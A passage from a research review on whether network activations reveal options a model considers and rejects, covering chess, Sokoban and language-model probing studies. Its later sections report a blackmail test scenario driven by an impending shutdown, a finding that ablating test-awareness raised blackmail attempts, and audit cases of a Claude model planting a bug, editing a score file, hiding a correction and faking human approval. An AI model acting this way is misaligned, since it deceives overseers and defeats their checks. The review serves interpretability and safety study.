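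Leela seems to have computed many of the forgotten solutions before dropping them, rather than reaching the right move by luck in a middle layer. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used on solved puzzles gave similar results on the forgotten ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe predicted the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela dropped the winning solution only at the MLP in the last layer.

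Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Part of this improvement may come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved without it.

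This could count as a thin rejection, since the winning move was a candidate and a preference learned in training seems to have counted against it, much like a low cached value. But Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from any position. When the researchers applied it to the resulting positions, it rated the one after the dropped move higher in 97% of cases. The preference therefore seems to be against a type of move, regardless of the position it leads to. Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network implements this preference.

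### A box, a corridor and a change of plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. The network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps a memory between runs. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and the network updates it three times before each move, in steps the researchers call ticks.

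For every square, linear probes trained on the agent's activations predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions form routes from boxes to targets.

One level has a box at the upper left and a corridor leading to a target near the center. At the first tick, the arrows showed the box going down into the corridor and along it to the target. This route is shorter, but it can't work because the agent would have to stand to the left of the box to push it along the corridor, and the box would block the way there. The box would also cut the agent off from a second box and target. Over the following ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that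 works. Because several ticks pass between moves, the network can form and drop a plan without any sign of it on the board.

The decoded plans also influence what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short route or a long one, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short route or a long one. They then added the probes' directions to the network's memory, marking the short route as unused and pointing towards the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of the first set of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the second. With directions from untrained probes, it walked the long route in 28% to 34% and pushed the box along it in 4% to 32%.

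When the researchers held the agent still for five moves, giving the network more time to compute, the decoded plans also became better predictions of what the agent would do later. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that an agent with a network of this kind sometimes gains this extra time on its own by walking in circles at the start of a level, and that training encourages this.

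Bush and colleagues say that the agent in the corridor level appears to evaluate its first plan and find it infeasible. They inferred this from watching the arrows change in a level they had designed to make such changes visible. But the arrows could have changed the same way if the longer route had taken more ticks to build up and then displaced the short one. Showing that the obstacle caused the change requires intervening on the obstacle's effect inside the network.

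### How a wall removes a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) carried out such an intervention on a Sokoban network with the same design. They first found they could read its plans without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent planned movement, so a high value on a square might mean that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced its success by only 10.5%.

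The connections between channels extend a route square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values, and the connections that extend a route also pass these values back along it. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a large level:

1. A route grows backward from the target to a junction, where it could continue straight or turn. The connections for straight lines are stronger, so it continues straight.
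2. The route reaches a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.
3. The second wall produces a strong negative value, which spreads back along the route.
4. The straight route weakens at the junction, and the turn it had been suppressing becomes active.
5. The new route grows until it meets the one coming from the box, which completes the plan.

The researchers then changed the values near the second wall from negative to positive. The failed route no longer shrank back, and the network's plan went through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, on cases where part of a route had lost more than half its strength just after the value at a neighboring square turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, roughly ten to fifty steps ahead, but only 48.9% in the channels for nearer moves. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute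 the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the near-term channels.

This experiment comes closest of these to showing a rejected option. The network represented a route, then dropped it because of an obstacle. When the researchers reversed the obstacle's signal, the route stayed. The evaluation is very simple, only a negative number spreading back from a wall, but it depends on whether this particular route works.

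### Routes that lose without a fault

The same network also drops routes that have nothing wrong with them. In one level, pushing a box down and then right was as good as pushing it right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but near-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. The pharmacy model could similarly lose the idea of changing the date.

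The network does not seem to compare the lengths of routes either, although it usually takes the shorter one. The researchers gave it two partly built routes, with total lengths of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. It normally chooses short routes because it finishes building them first, so it can drop a long route without assessing its length.

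A probe would show much the same pattern for a blocked route and an outcompeted one, with the route appearing and then fading. Taufeeque and colleagues could distinguish the two cases because they knew where the walls were, had traced the connections involved, and could alter each separately. They found similar channels and connections in four other networks trained from different random starting points, but they report the wall test only for the original network.

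### What limits the comparison with language models?

Jenner and colleagues say that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models. The Sokoban results also call for caution, partly because the network is recurrent. It processes the same board many times, so it has time to extend a route and then retract it when it fails. A language model has a fixed number of layers for each token. It can continue a computation over several tokens, but every new token also changes the text it is working on. So far, there is no reported case of Leela, which also lacks recurrence, extending a line and then replacing it because it didn't work. But planning may not require recurrence, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of it in a non-recurrent Sokoban network.

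The fixed set of actions also makes plans much easier to find. A Sokoban agent has four possible moves, and both networks store information about a square at a matching place in their activations, so researchers know what to look for and where. A language model can describe or carry out an action such as changing the date on a prescription in many ways, and the action doesn't correspond to a board square that researchers could use to locate it in the activations.

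For forbidden options, the most important difference is whether the option would achieve the goal. The network dropped the blocked Sokoban route because that route could not reach the target, whereas changing the prescription date would work. A model that rejected the change would have to represent something other than failure, such as a rule or a harm. None of the Sokoban experiments included a route that would solve the level but was forbidden. Leela's forgotten sacrifices are more similar because they would have won, but a preference for safe play counted against them, rather than a prohibition.

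## Can activations reveal the path a language model did not choose?

In chess or Sokoban, researchers can work out where a rejected move would have led. They can do the same with a language model by describing a small graph (a set of points joined by links) in the prompt and asking the model to find a route through it. They then know every possible route, including the ones the model doesn't take.

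Experiments of this kind have produced conflicting results. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that activations carry information about a correct path the model could have given but didn't. Sion looked for an unchosen path in a larger model, ruled out more of the ways a probe can succeed by accident, and did not detect one.

### Information about a second correct path

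Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers, built like the smallest version of GPT-3, on 16 million path-finding problems per task. Each prompt lists the links of a graph in random order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2. For example, a simplified prompt with the links 1–9, 7–2, 9–5, 1–3, 3–7 and 5–2 has two correct answers, 1 9 5 2 and 1 3 7 2.

The real graphs also contain decoys, which are paths that begin at the start and are as long as the correct paths but never reach the goal. The paths share no intermediate points. When the model writes one correct path, the other is an equally good option it did not choose. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call a model "branch-aware" if it keeps several plausible continuations available before it commits to one. To test for this, they checked whether activations from before the answer share more information with the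 unused correct path than with a decoy.

These activations are too large to compare directly, at about 590,000 numbers per prompt in the task with short paths. The researchers therefore compressed them with a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which works in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns all the activations for a prompt into a single vector.
2. The system replaces this vector with the nearest of 256 stored vectors. The number of that stored vector becomes the prompt's code.
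3. A decoder network tries to rebuild the original activations from the stored vector. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the stored vectors to make the copy more accurate.

A second VQ-VAE compressed each short path into one of 512 codes. The error in the rebuilt activations was on average 75% as large as the activations themselves, but the codes only have to preserve broad differences between prompts.

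The researchers then calculated the mutual information between the activation codes and the path codes, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of prompts in which codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares in which each occurs. If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) times p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. With two activation codes and two path codes, each occurring in half the prompts, the mutual information would be 1 bit, using base-2 logarithms, if each activation code were always paired with a different path code. If this pairing held in 80% of prompts, it would be 0.28 bits.

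Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the mutual information between a model's activations and the correct path it did not use, then divided it by the mutual information between the activations and a decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations share more information with the unused correct path than with the decoy. The researchers used only problems the model had solved, and compared models trained to predict the next token with models trained to predict the next two tokens.

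| Points between start and goal | Training | Ratio | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Two | Next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Four | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Four | Next two tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the models preserve information about correct paths they don't use, and that this information weakens as paths get longer. The second conclusion is less certain because they used one code for the whole path when paths were short, but averaged the mutual information for each intermediate point when paths were long. The fall from 7.60 to 1.45 may therefore partly reflect the change of method.

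The method avoids the risk that a trained probe does part of the reasoning itself. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also checked the method on artificial data with known mutual information. The codes ranked the cases correctly, even when each underlying label corresponded to 16 unrelated texts.

However, mutual information is an average over many prompts, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say their approach can't interpret individual ones. A model could have a ratio of 7.60 if it represented the second path on some prompts and not at all on others, so the ratio can't show that the model considered the alternative in any particular case.

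### Where the extra information could come from

A model might pick up information about both correct paths without comparing them. If it works backward from the goal, it will reach the last intermediate point of each correct path but not those of the decoys. There is some evidence of backward search with short paths, where the activations from before the answer shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving the problem from the goal backward. If the model searches this way, its activations would contain information about the unused path, but only as a by-product of the search.

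The ratio could also exceed 1 if the activations represented only the path the model was about to write. Suppose the model usually picks whichever correct path has lower numbers. If its activations show that it is about to write a path with fairly high numbers, the other correct path probably has even higher ones. The chosen path would then give information about the unused one, but hardly any about the decoy, which was never an alternative to it. The decoy comparison does not rule this out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that the paths share no points, but the model's preferences could still make one path informative about the other.

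### A preregistered test that failed

Sion ran into a similar problem while studying Gemma 4 31B. Each prompt describes a "world" with two actions, A and B. Each action leads to a reward through a chain of arbitrarily labeled states, and the model must answer with the letter of the better action. Sion did not use three other models because they scored close to chance even on short chains. In the main test, which used longer chains, Gemma chose correctly in 48 of 60 worlds.

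The first plan was to probe for the final state of the unchosen branch. In 300 pilot worlds, however, this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it from the smallest number alone. Sion changed the target to the second state on the unchosen branch, which the probe had to identify from six labels.

The probe gave each label c a score:

$$s(c \mid z) = z^{\top} U V^{\top} e(c)$$

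The activation z comes from the last token before the answer. The vector e(c), called a key, stands for the label. The learned matrices U and V reduce the activation and the key to eight numbers each, and the score is the dot product of the two results. The probe picks the label with the highest score.

Sion used as keys the vectors that Gemma assigns to the label's tokens before any layer processes them. These static keys are the same in every prompt, so they can't contain information about the graph.

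The worlds came in pairs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best action. A probe succeeded on a pair only if it was right in both worlds, which would happen about 2.8% of the time by guessing. Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance and evaluated it on the test data once. To pass, the probe had to beat four baselines, including one that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B.

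The probe was right in both worlds in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for the baseline using text and choice. The probe clearly beat only one of the four baselines, so it failed the only confirmatory test in the series. It had also done badly on the development data, but Sion kept to the plan instead of adjusting the probe before the final test.

### An insensitive probe and a target found by elimination

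Sion then went back to the development data to find out why the probe had failed. Sion tried many configurations on the same data, so the results are exploratory.

The probe was insensitive. It did little better than chance even at identifying the first state on the chosen branch, which the prompt links directly to the chosen action. By contrast, linear probes recovered the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy in most layers, and they could also read the difference between the two rewards. The problem was therefore in matching activations to labels through static keys, and the failed test provides little evidence about whether Gemma represents the unchosen branch.

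Sion next replaced the static keys with contextual keys, the activations at the point where the model reads each label. The probe then found the second unchosen state in both worlds of a pair up to 69% of the time. However, it could have done so by elimination, because the second level of each graph contains only two states, one on each branch, and knowing which is on the chosen branch identifies the other.

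To see how well elimination works, Sion built a decoder that first identified the chosen branch's second state and then selected the other one. It was right in 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe. The activations might still contain separate information about the unchosen branch, but accuracy on this task can't show whether they do. More data would not have helped, so Sion cancelled a second confirmatory test that was already prepared.

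Contextual keys create another difficulty because an activation at a label can reflect everything the model has read up to that point, including links between states. In some settings, a control that used only the keys and the model's choice perfectly identified the chosen branch's first state. A probe with contextual keys could therefore succeed even if the activation just before the answer contained no information about the graph.

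### Two worlds that differ only off the chosen path

In the redesigned experiment, the unchosen branch has two possible continuations. One leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and they swap positions between the two worlds of a pair. This drawing shows a simplified pair with invented labels and rewards, and leaves out the dead end on the chosen branch.

```
World 1                             World 2

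A → K → L → M → reward 9            A → K → L → M → reward 9

B → P → Q → S → reward 4            B → P → Q → T → dead end
      ↘ R → T → dead end                  ↘ R → S → reward 4
```

The best action is A in both worlds. The probe has to predict whether Q or R leads to the reward on the other branch. The correct answer is Q in World 1 and R in World 2.

Elimination no longer works, because a decoder that has identified K, L and M as the chosen path can rule those out, but Q and R both remain in either world. With only the choice and the list of labels as input, the decoder must give the same answer in both worlds. If that answer is Q, it is right in World 1 and wrong in World 2, so the decoder's accuracy is 50%.

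The same limit applies to a decoder that also has the contextual keys, provided they don't change between the worlds. In the "late" version of the prompt, Sion kept them the same by putting the lines stating that P leads to Q and R before the lines that differ. Later text can't affect the keys for Q and R, and Sion confirmed that they were identical to the last bit in 1,000 pairs. The probe can then determine which continuation leads to the reward only from the activation just before the answer. In the "early" version, the lines that differ come first, so the keys can differ too.

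Sion also corrected the scoring. At first, he counted a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But a probe could detect that the worlds differ and always give opposite answers, without identifying which is which. It would get both right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half. In a simulation, such a probe counted as a discovery every time under the original rule. Before collecting the new activations, Sion switched to accuracy on single worlds, where this probe scores 50%, the same as guessing.

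### What the redesigned test found

In the first run, the probe scored 0.479 on the unchosen continuation in the late version. But it identified the chosen branch's first state only 39.9% of the time, well below the required 80%, so Sion classed the result as inconclusive. Sion then added 3,000 worlds, selected a layer based only on how well the probe identified that first state, and tested the probe on unseen worlds.

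The table lists the main results from the whole series. A "family" is a group of worlds made from the same basic graph.

| What the probe had to find | Accuracy | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second unchosen state, static keys | 0.020 of pairs | 0.195 from text and choice | Confirmatory |
| Second unchosen state, contextual keys | 0.688 of pairs | 0.818 by elimination | Exploratory |
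| First chosen state, redesigned worlds | 0.886 | 0.80 required | Sensitivity control, set in advance |
| Chosen continuation, redesigned worlds | 0.756 | 0.50 by guessing | Sensitivity control, set in advance |
| Unchosen continuation, late version | 0.521 | 0.50 by guessing | Exploratory |
| Unchosen continuation, early version | 0.703 | 0.50 by guessing | Exploratory, after the planned analyses |
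| Chosen continuation, identical keys | 0.712 | 0.50 by guessing | Exploratory, after the planned analyses, 26 families |

The probe passed both sensitivity controls but could not detect the unchosen continuation in the late version. Its score was 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557, so a large effect is unlikely, at least for this probe, layer and token position, but a small one remains possible. Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and decided not to run it.

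The second sensitivity control was easier than the late test because it included versions of the worlds where the keys could help, which they could not in the late test. The last row of the table is the closest comparison to the late test. The keys there were identical, and the chosen continuation was still readable in 71.2% of cases. This suggests that the path Gemma takes is more accessible than the path it does not take. But Sion selected those 26 families after seeing the results and treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study.

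The early version shows that Gemma's activations contain some information about the unchosen branch. In this version, the model read which continuation leads to the reward before it reached the labels Q and R in the lines for P. The probe found the right continuation 70.3% of the time, while a decoder that used only the keys scored 44.5% and the best control scored 51.7%. The keys alone were therefore not enough for these controls, and the probe seems to have also needed the activation before the answer. But Gemma may have linked Q to the reward simply because it had just read that Q leads there, so the result doesn't show that it followed the unchosen branch while deciding.

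The whole series is by a single author, Sion, and has not been independently replicated. Replicating it would be cheap, since Sion has published the code and puts the total cost of renting computers at about four dollars.

### Answers that were still open

In these tasks, the prompt sets out the alternatives. Writing a long answer creates other alternatives, because at many points the model could have written a different word and reached a different answer.

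*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a way to measure which outcomes are still open at each token of an answer, and how likely each one is. Researchers go back to each token in a finished answer, substitute other likely tokens, let the model complete the text many times, and look at how often each final answer appears. In GPT-3.5, a single token could sometimes turn low confidence in an answer into high confidence.

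*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a short workshop paper, applied this method to Llama-3.2 3B and compared the outcomes that were still open with the model's activations. One problem was to find the percentage profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 would make a 10% profit. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly, then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss", and ended with a 3% loss. It had a good chance of reaching the right answer until it wrote the word "loss", when that chance fell to almost zero.

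Zur and colleagues tried to steer the model towards "3% profit" from different points in this text. Steering often worked before the word "loss" but hardly ever after it. Across the tokens of this example, steering success correlated with the model's probability of reaching that answer unaided (0.57, with both on a log scale). The correlation averaged 0.64 over four examples. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the model was uncertain.

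They take this as a sign that steering works best while alternative paths are still available to the model. But the text changes at the same moment. Once the model has written that it will calculate a loss, every later token can draw on that sentence, and steering has to counteract its influence. The model might therefore become harder to steer even if it had never represented the other answer.

A second experiment accounts better for the influence of the text. For ten algebra questions, Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the probabilities of the possible answers from Llama's activation at each token. As a control, they ran the same text through a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained probes on its activations. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. The error was 0.11 for the probes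 on Llama's activations, 0.19 for those on Gemma's, and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

Most of the information the probes needed was therefore available to any model that read the text. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's activations also held information about its own tendencies, though part of the gap may exist because Gemma is smaller and represents text differently.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) likewise reports that activations partway through a model's reasoning carry a rich signal about what it is likely to do later. The features that encode this signal differ from those researchers typically use for steering, so a direction that can push a model towards an answer may not represent how likely the model is to give it.

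Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that the activations encode the odds of different outcomes. An activation could encode a 60% chance of "profit" and a 40% chance of "loss" without containing any of the steps that lead to either answer.

### Why do the results differ?

The tasks gave the models different reasons to represent an alternative. In path-finding, the model had to write out a path, and either correct path could have been the target in training, so a model that predicts well should give some probability to both. Gemma only had to write A or B, so it could have found the largest reward and traced it back to A without following the other branch. Swapping Q and R changes neither the better action nor the reward available on the unchosen branch, so Gemma could ignore the difference between them and still choose correctly.

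The models were also trained very differently. The path-finders were trained only on millions of similar graphs, whereas Gemma is a general model that was given the task in a prompt. Gemma chose correctly in only about 72% of the redesigned worlds, and Sion excluded the rest from the analysis. If a model compares two routes mainly when the choice is difficult for it, excluding those worlds would have removed some of the most useful cases.

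Where activations are measured also matters. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues summarized activations from many layers and from positions throughout the prompt, including those where the links of the unused path appeared. In the late version, Sion's probe used one layer at the last token. Gemma may have stored information about the unchosen branch at the tokens that describe it, where attention could retrieve it if needed. The probe would have missed that information, but a summary of the whole prompt might have picked it up.

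Sion kept the model's choice the same within each pair, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not, so their ratio may include information that comes indirectly from the chosen path. Applying the paired design to their task could test this. For example, the model might write 1 9 5 2 on a prompt where the unused correct path is 1 3 7 2 and a decoy is 1 4 8 6. Swapping the last numbers of the two unused paths gives 1 3 7 6 and 1 4 8 2, which makes the first a decoy and the second correct. If the model still writes 1 9 5 2 but its activations now carry more information about 4 and 8 than about 3 and 7, the chosen path can't be the source of that change.

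## Is a forbidden option present inside a model that does not take it?

In the path-finding tasks, some paths went unused, but none were forbidden. Changing the date on an expired prescription is forbidden, and the rule against it may itself cause the model to represent that option.

Researchers can study this effect most cleanly by forbidding a thought instead of an act.

### Telling a model not to think of something

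Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", they applied the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. "Orange" topped the list in a range of layers, although the word appeared in neither the instruction nor the sentence.

They repeated the test on several Claude models with three kinds of task:

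- The model thinks of something in a given category, such as citrus fruits, while copying a sentence.
- The model works out an expression such as 3² − 2 while copying. In one example, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers.
- The model silently counts the characters in each line of a passage as it reads. After a line of 40 characters, the list contained "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41.

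The researchers told the model to focus on the target, told it to ignore the target, or gave no instruction about it. With no instruction, the target almost never appeared in the readout. With an instruction to focus, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. With an instruction to ignore it, the target appeared much less often, but still in some trials.

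Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to the "white bear" effect, in which people think of a white bear more often after someone tells them not to. But the prompts with no instruction didn't mention the target, so the difference could come from reading about the target and not from the prohibition.

Further tests in an appendix support this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues added prompts that mentioned the target without any instruction. In the category and arithmetic tasks, a bare mention put the target in the readout on most trials, nearly as often as an instruction to focus on it. The command "whatever you do, do not think about X" gave about the same rate as a mention. Saying that the target was irrelevant to the task produced a much lower rate in every model. The counting task followed a different pattern, perhaps because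 it is harder to do and to explain. In Opus 4.5, the share of correct numbers ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the instruction to count.

So telling a model not to think about something seems to have little effect beyond that of mentioning it. If the pharmacy's instructions prohibit changing dates, we should expect words about changing dates in the readout, whether or not the model treats changing them as an option.

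Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with a different measure. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a sentence, told them to think or not to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" as they wrote, and measured how closely their activations matched a vector for that word. The match was weaker under "don't think" than under "think", but still above the baseline. This held for every model tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and promising a reward for thinking about the word worked much like a direct instruction. More recent models showed some signs of a clearer separation between thinking about a word and saying it.

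Lindsey measured the strength of a representation, while Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the target topped a list. A weakened representation can still be the strongest one at some token, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree about how well "don't think" works.

The readout also contained what looks like a comment on the failure. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about 40 things, including the Golden Gate Bridge, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials and a word beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

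Anthropic suggests that Claude notices when its control fails. The researchers are more tentative, since the words taken as evidence could be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Their data can hardly distinguish between these explanations, because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, leaving almost no successful attempts for comparison.

### When avoiding an answer depends on representing it

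Another experiment tested whether a model uses its representation of a forbidden answer to avoid giving that answer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it. One implied France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. They kept 63 items that the model answered correctly under both instructions, then ablated the direction for the implied answer.

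The effect of removing "France" depended on the layer. Removing it in later layers, about 75% to 92% of the way through the model, made the model less likely to say the word under either question. After removal in earlier layers, at 38% to 54%, the model could still name France about as well as before, but it said "France" roughly five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Weakening a different concept from the same category by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

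The model therefore needed an early representation of France to avoid outputting "France". This is better evidence than a word in a readout because it shows that the representation of an unchosen answer helped keep the model from choosing it.

Still, the model can hardly do this task any other way, because to name a country that a sentence does not describe, it has to work out which one the sentence does describe. And "France" is wrong only because the question excludes it, so the model doesn't have to judge whether saying it would be harmful or unwise. By contrast, the pharmacy model could refuse the refill without working out how to forge the date.

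### A blackmail that never happens

Anthropic has a test scenario meant to tempt models into blackmail. The model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day. It also learns from the emails that the executive is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues gave this scenario to Sonnet 4.5 and took readings of its activations before it wrote anything.

While the model read about the affair, the readout contained "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, it contained "threat", "survival" and "preservation". At the last position before the model's turn, it included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". The researchers interpret this sequence as the model identifying a chance for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence, and considering coercion as a response.

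Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, 30 on each of six prompts. Anthropic writes that it "never does", but 180 runs can't rule out a rate of about 1%.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the readout early in the prompt, so the model may have behaved well partly because it recognized a test. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "simulation" and "mock". The share of runs in which the model's reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model now attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%).

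Other evidence suggests that such words do track awareness of being tested. The researchers built a score from the lens readings for "fictional" and "simulation" and applied it to Opus 4.6. When they used versions of test prompts that read more like real use, the average score fell on all eleven sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. They did not validate "leverage" or "threatening" in this way.

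The ablation shows that changing how Sonnet 4.5 represents its situation can lead it to attempt blackmail. The researchers compared the ablated model only with the unaltered one, so we don't know how often removing 28 unrelated directions would lead to blackmail. The result also doesn't show that the unaltered model considered blackmail and rejected it because of the test. A model might think of blackmail only if it takes the emails as real rather than staged. We also learn little about what the "leverage" and "threatening" representations do, because the ablation didn't target them.

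The clearest sign that the model evaluated blackmail is in its text. In most runs with the ablation, it still declined, with reasoning such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". In the unaltered runs, the model typically began its reasoning by calling the scenario a test. Unlike the pharmacy model, it therefore gave written reasons for refusing, although a model can also write reasons to justify a choice it has already made.

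### Do the words stand for an option?

Any attentive reader of these emails might think of most of the words in the readout. The emails describe a secret affair and an approaching shutdown, a combination meant to make blackmail tempting. Someone who read them as the opening of a thriller would also think of "leverage", without planning to blackmail anyone.

The lens can pick up words that are only associated with the text. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model lists of words, the readout after the single word "shark" contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", though the model was presumably not considering a submarine as an option. "Murder" and "assassination" may likewise reflect the theme of the story, since an email assistant has no obvious way to kill anyone. "Threatening" could too, or it could refer to the executive's threat against the assistant.

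On the other hand, some readouts contain more than an understanding of the text. In one prompt, a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all their pain was gone. While the finished model was still reading that sentence, its readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With 1,000 mg, a standard dose, it contained "safe". The base model's readout contained words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses. Training as an assistant therefore seems to make the readout include the assistant's own reactions to the text, and the blackmail words could be such reactions. Gurnee and colleagues don't report a base-model comparison for the blackmail emails.

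They also built a more expressive tool, the oracle lens, which describes an activation in short phrases instead of single words. They tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the blackmail emails, and the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". At the time stamp of the email about the shutdown, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The "my" suggests that the model takes the position of the assistant in the story. But another phrase began "The blackmail attempt focuses on", which sounds like a plot summary. An auxiliary model writes these phrases, and on average they account for only 31% of the variation in the test activations, so it would be risky to draw conclusions from their grammar.

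The standard lens can sometimes distinguish an action the model is about to take from one it has only read about. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but "repeat" was stronger in the readout after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the representations of "repeat" and "switch" reversed the model's choice.

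This shows that a readout can reflect a decision and not just the words of the prompt. But only the strategy the model was about to use was strongly present, and Sonnet 4.5 was not about to use blackmail. Either the lens also picks up options the model doesn't take, or the blackmail words come from something other than a decision. The readout alone can't distinguish these explanations. A test would have to change whether blackmail is possible while keeping the subject of the emails the same.

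*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the findings that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see the readouts as clear signs of covert deliberation. Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out a limit of a token-based lens. A model might have different representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, but the lens could show both as "dog". In the blackmail case, the lens might therefore not show whether the assistant is making a threat or receiving one.

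Butlin and colleagues also think it is fairly likely, but not yet established, that the representations in the readout form a single stream of thought. Different representations might instead become available through separate mechanisms, in which case "leverage" and "solution" could appear at the same token without being part of one idea.

### When the model goes through with it

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 included four cases in which the model acted deceptively or otherwise improperly. The table shows the words that Gurnee and colleagues found in the readout.

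| What the model did | Words in the readout | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, then decided to plant one and present it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" | Where it changed course, then on the verb "add" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | While it typed false values, and in the sentence where it decided to make the edit |
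| Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the correct one without saying so | "hiding", "secret" | Before the tool had answered, then just after the wrong answer |
| Had a subagent approve its action, then treated this as approval from a human | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | While it wrote the message, then as it acted |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. The lens can thus detect a forbidden act the model is about to carry out, much as it can detect a planned rhyme. These cases don't show whether it can also detect an act the model rejected. The word "hiding" probably came from the prompt, since Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to system instructions that described tool calls as private.

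The readout included "fraud" and "unsafe" while the model went ahead, so finding "wrong" in the readout of a model that refuses wouldn't show that this assessment caused the refusal.

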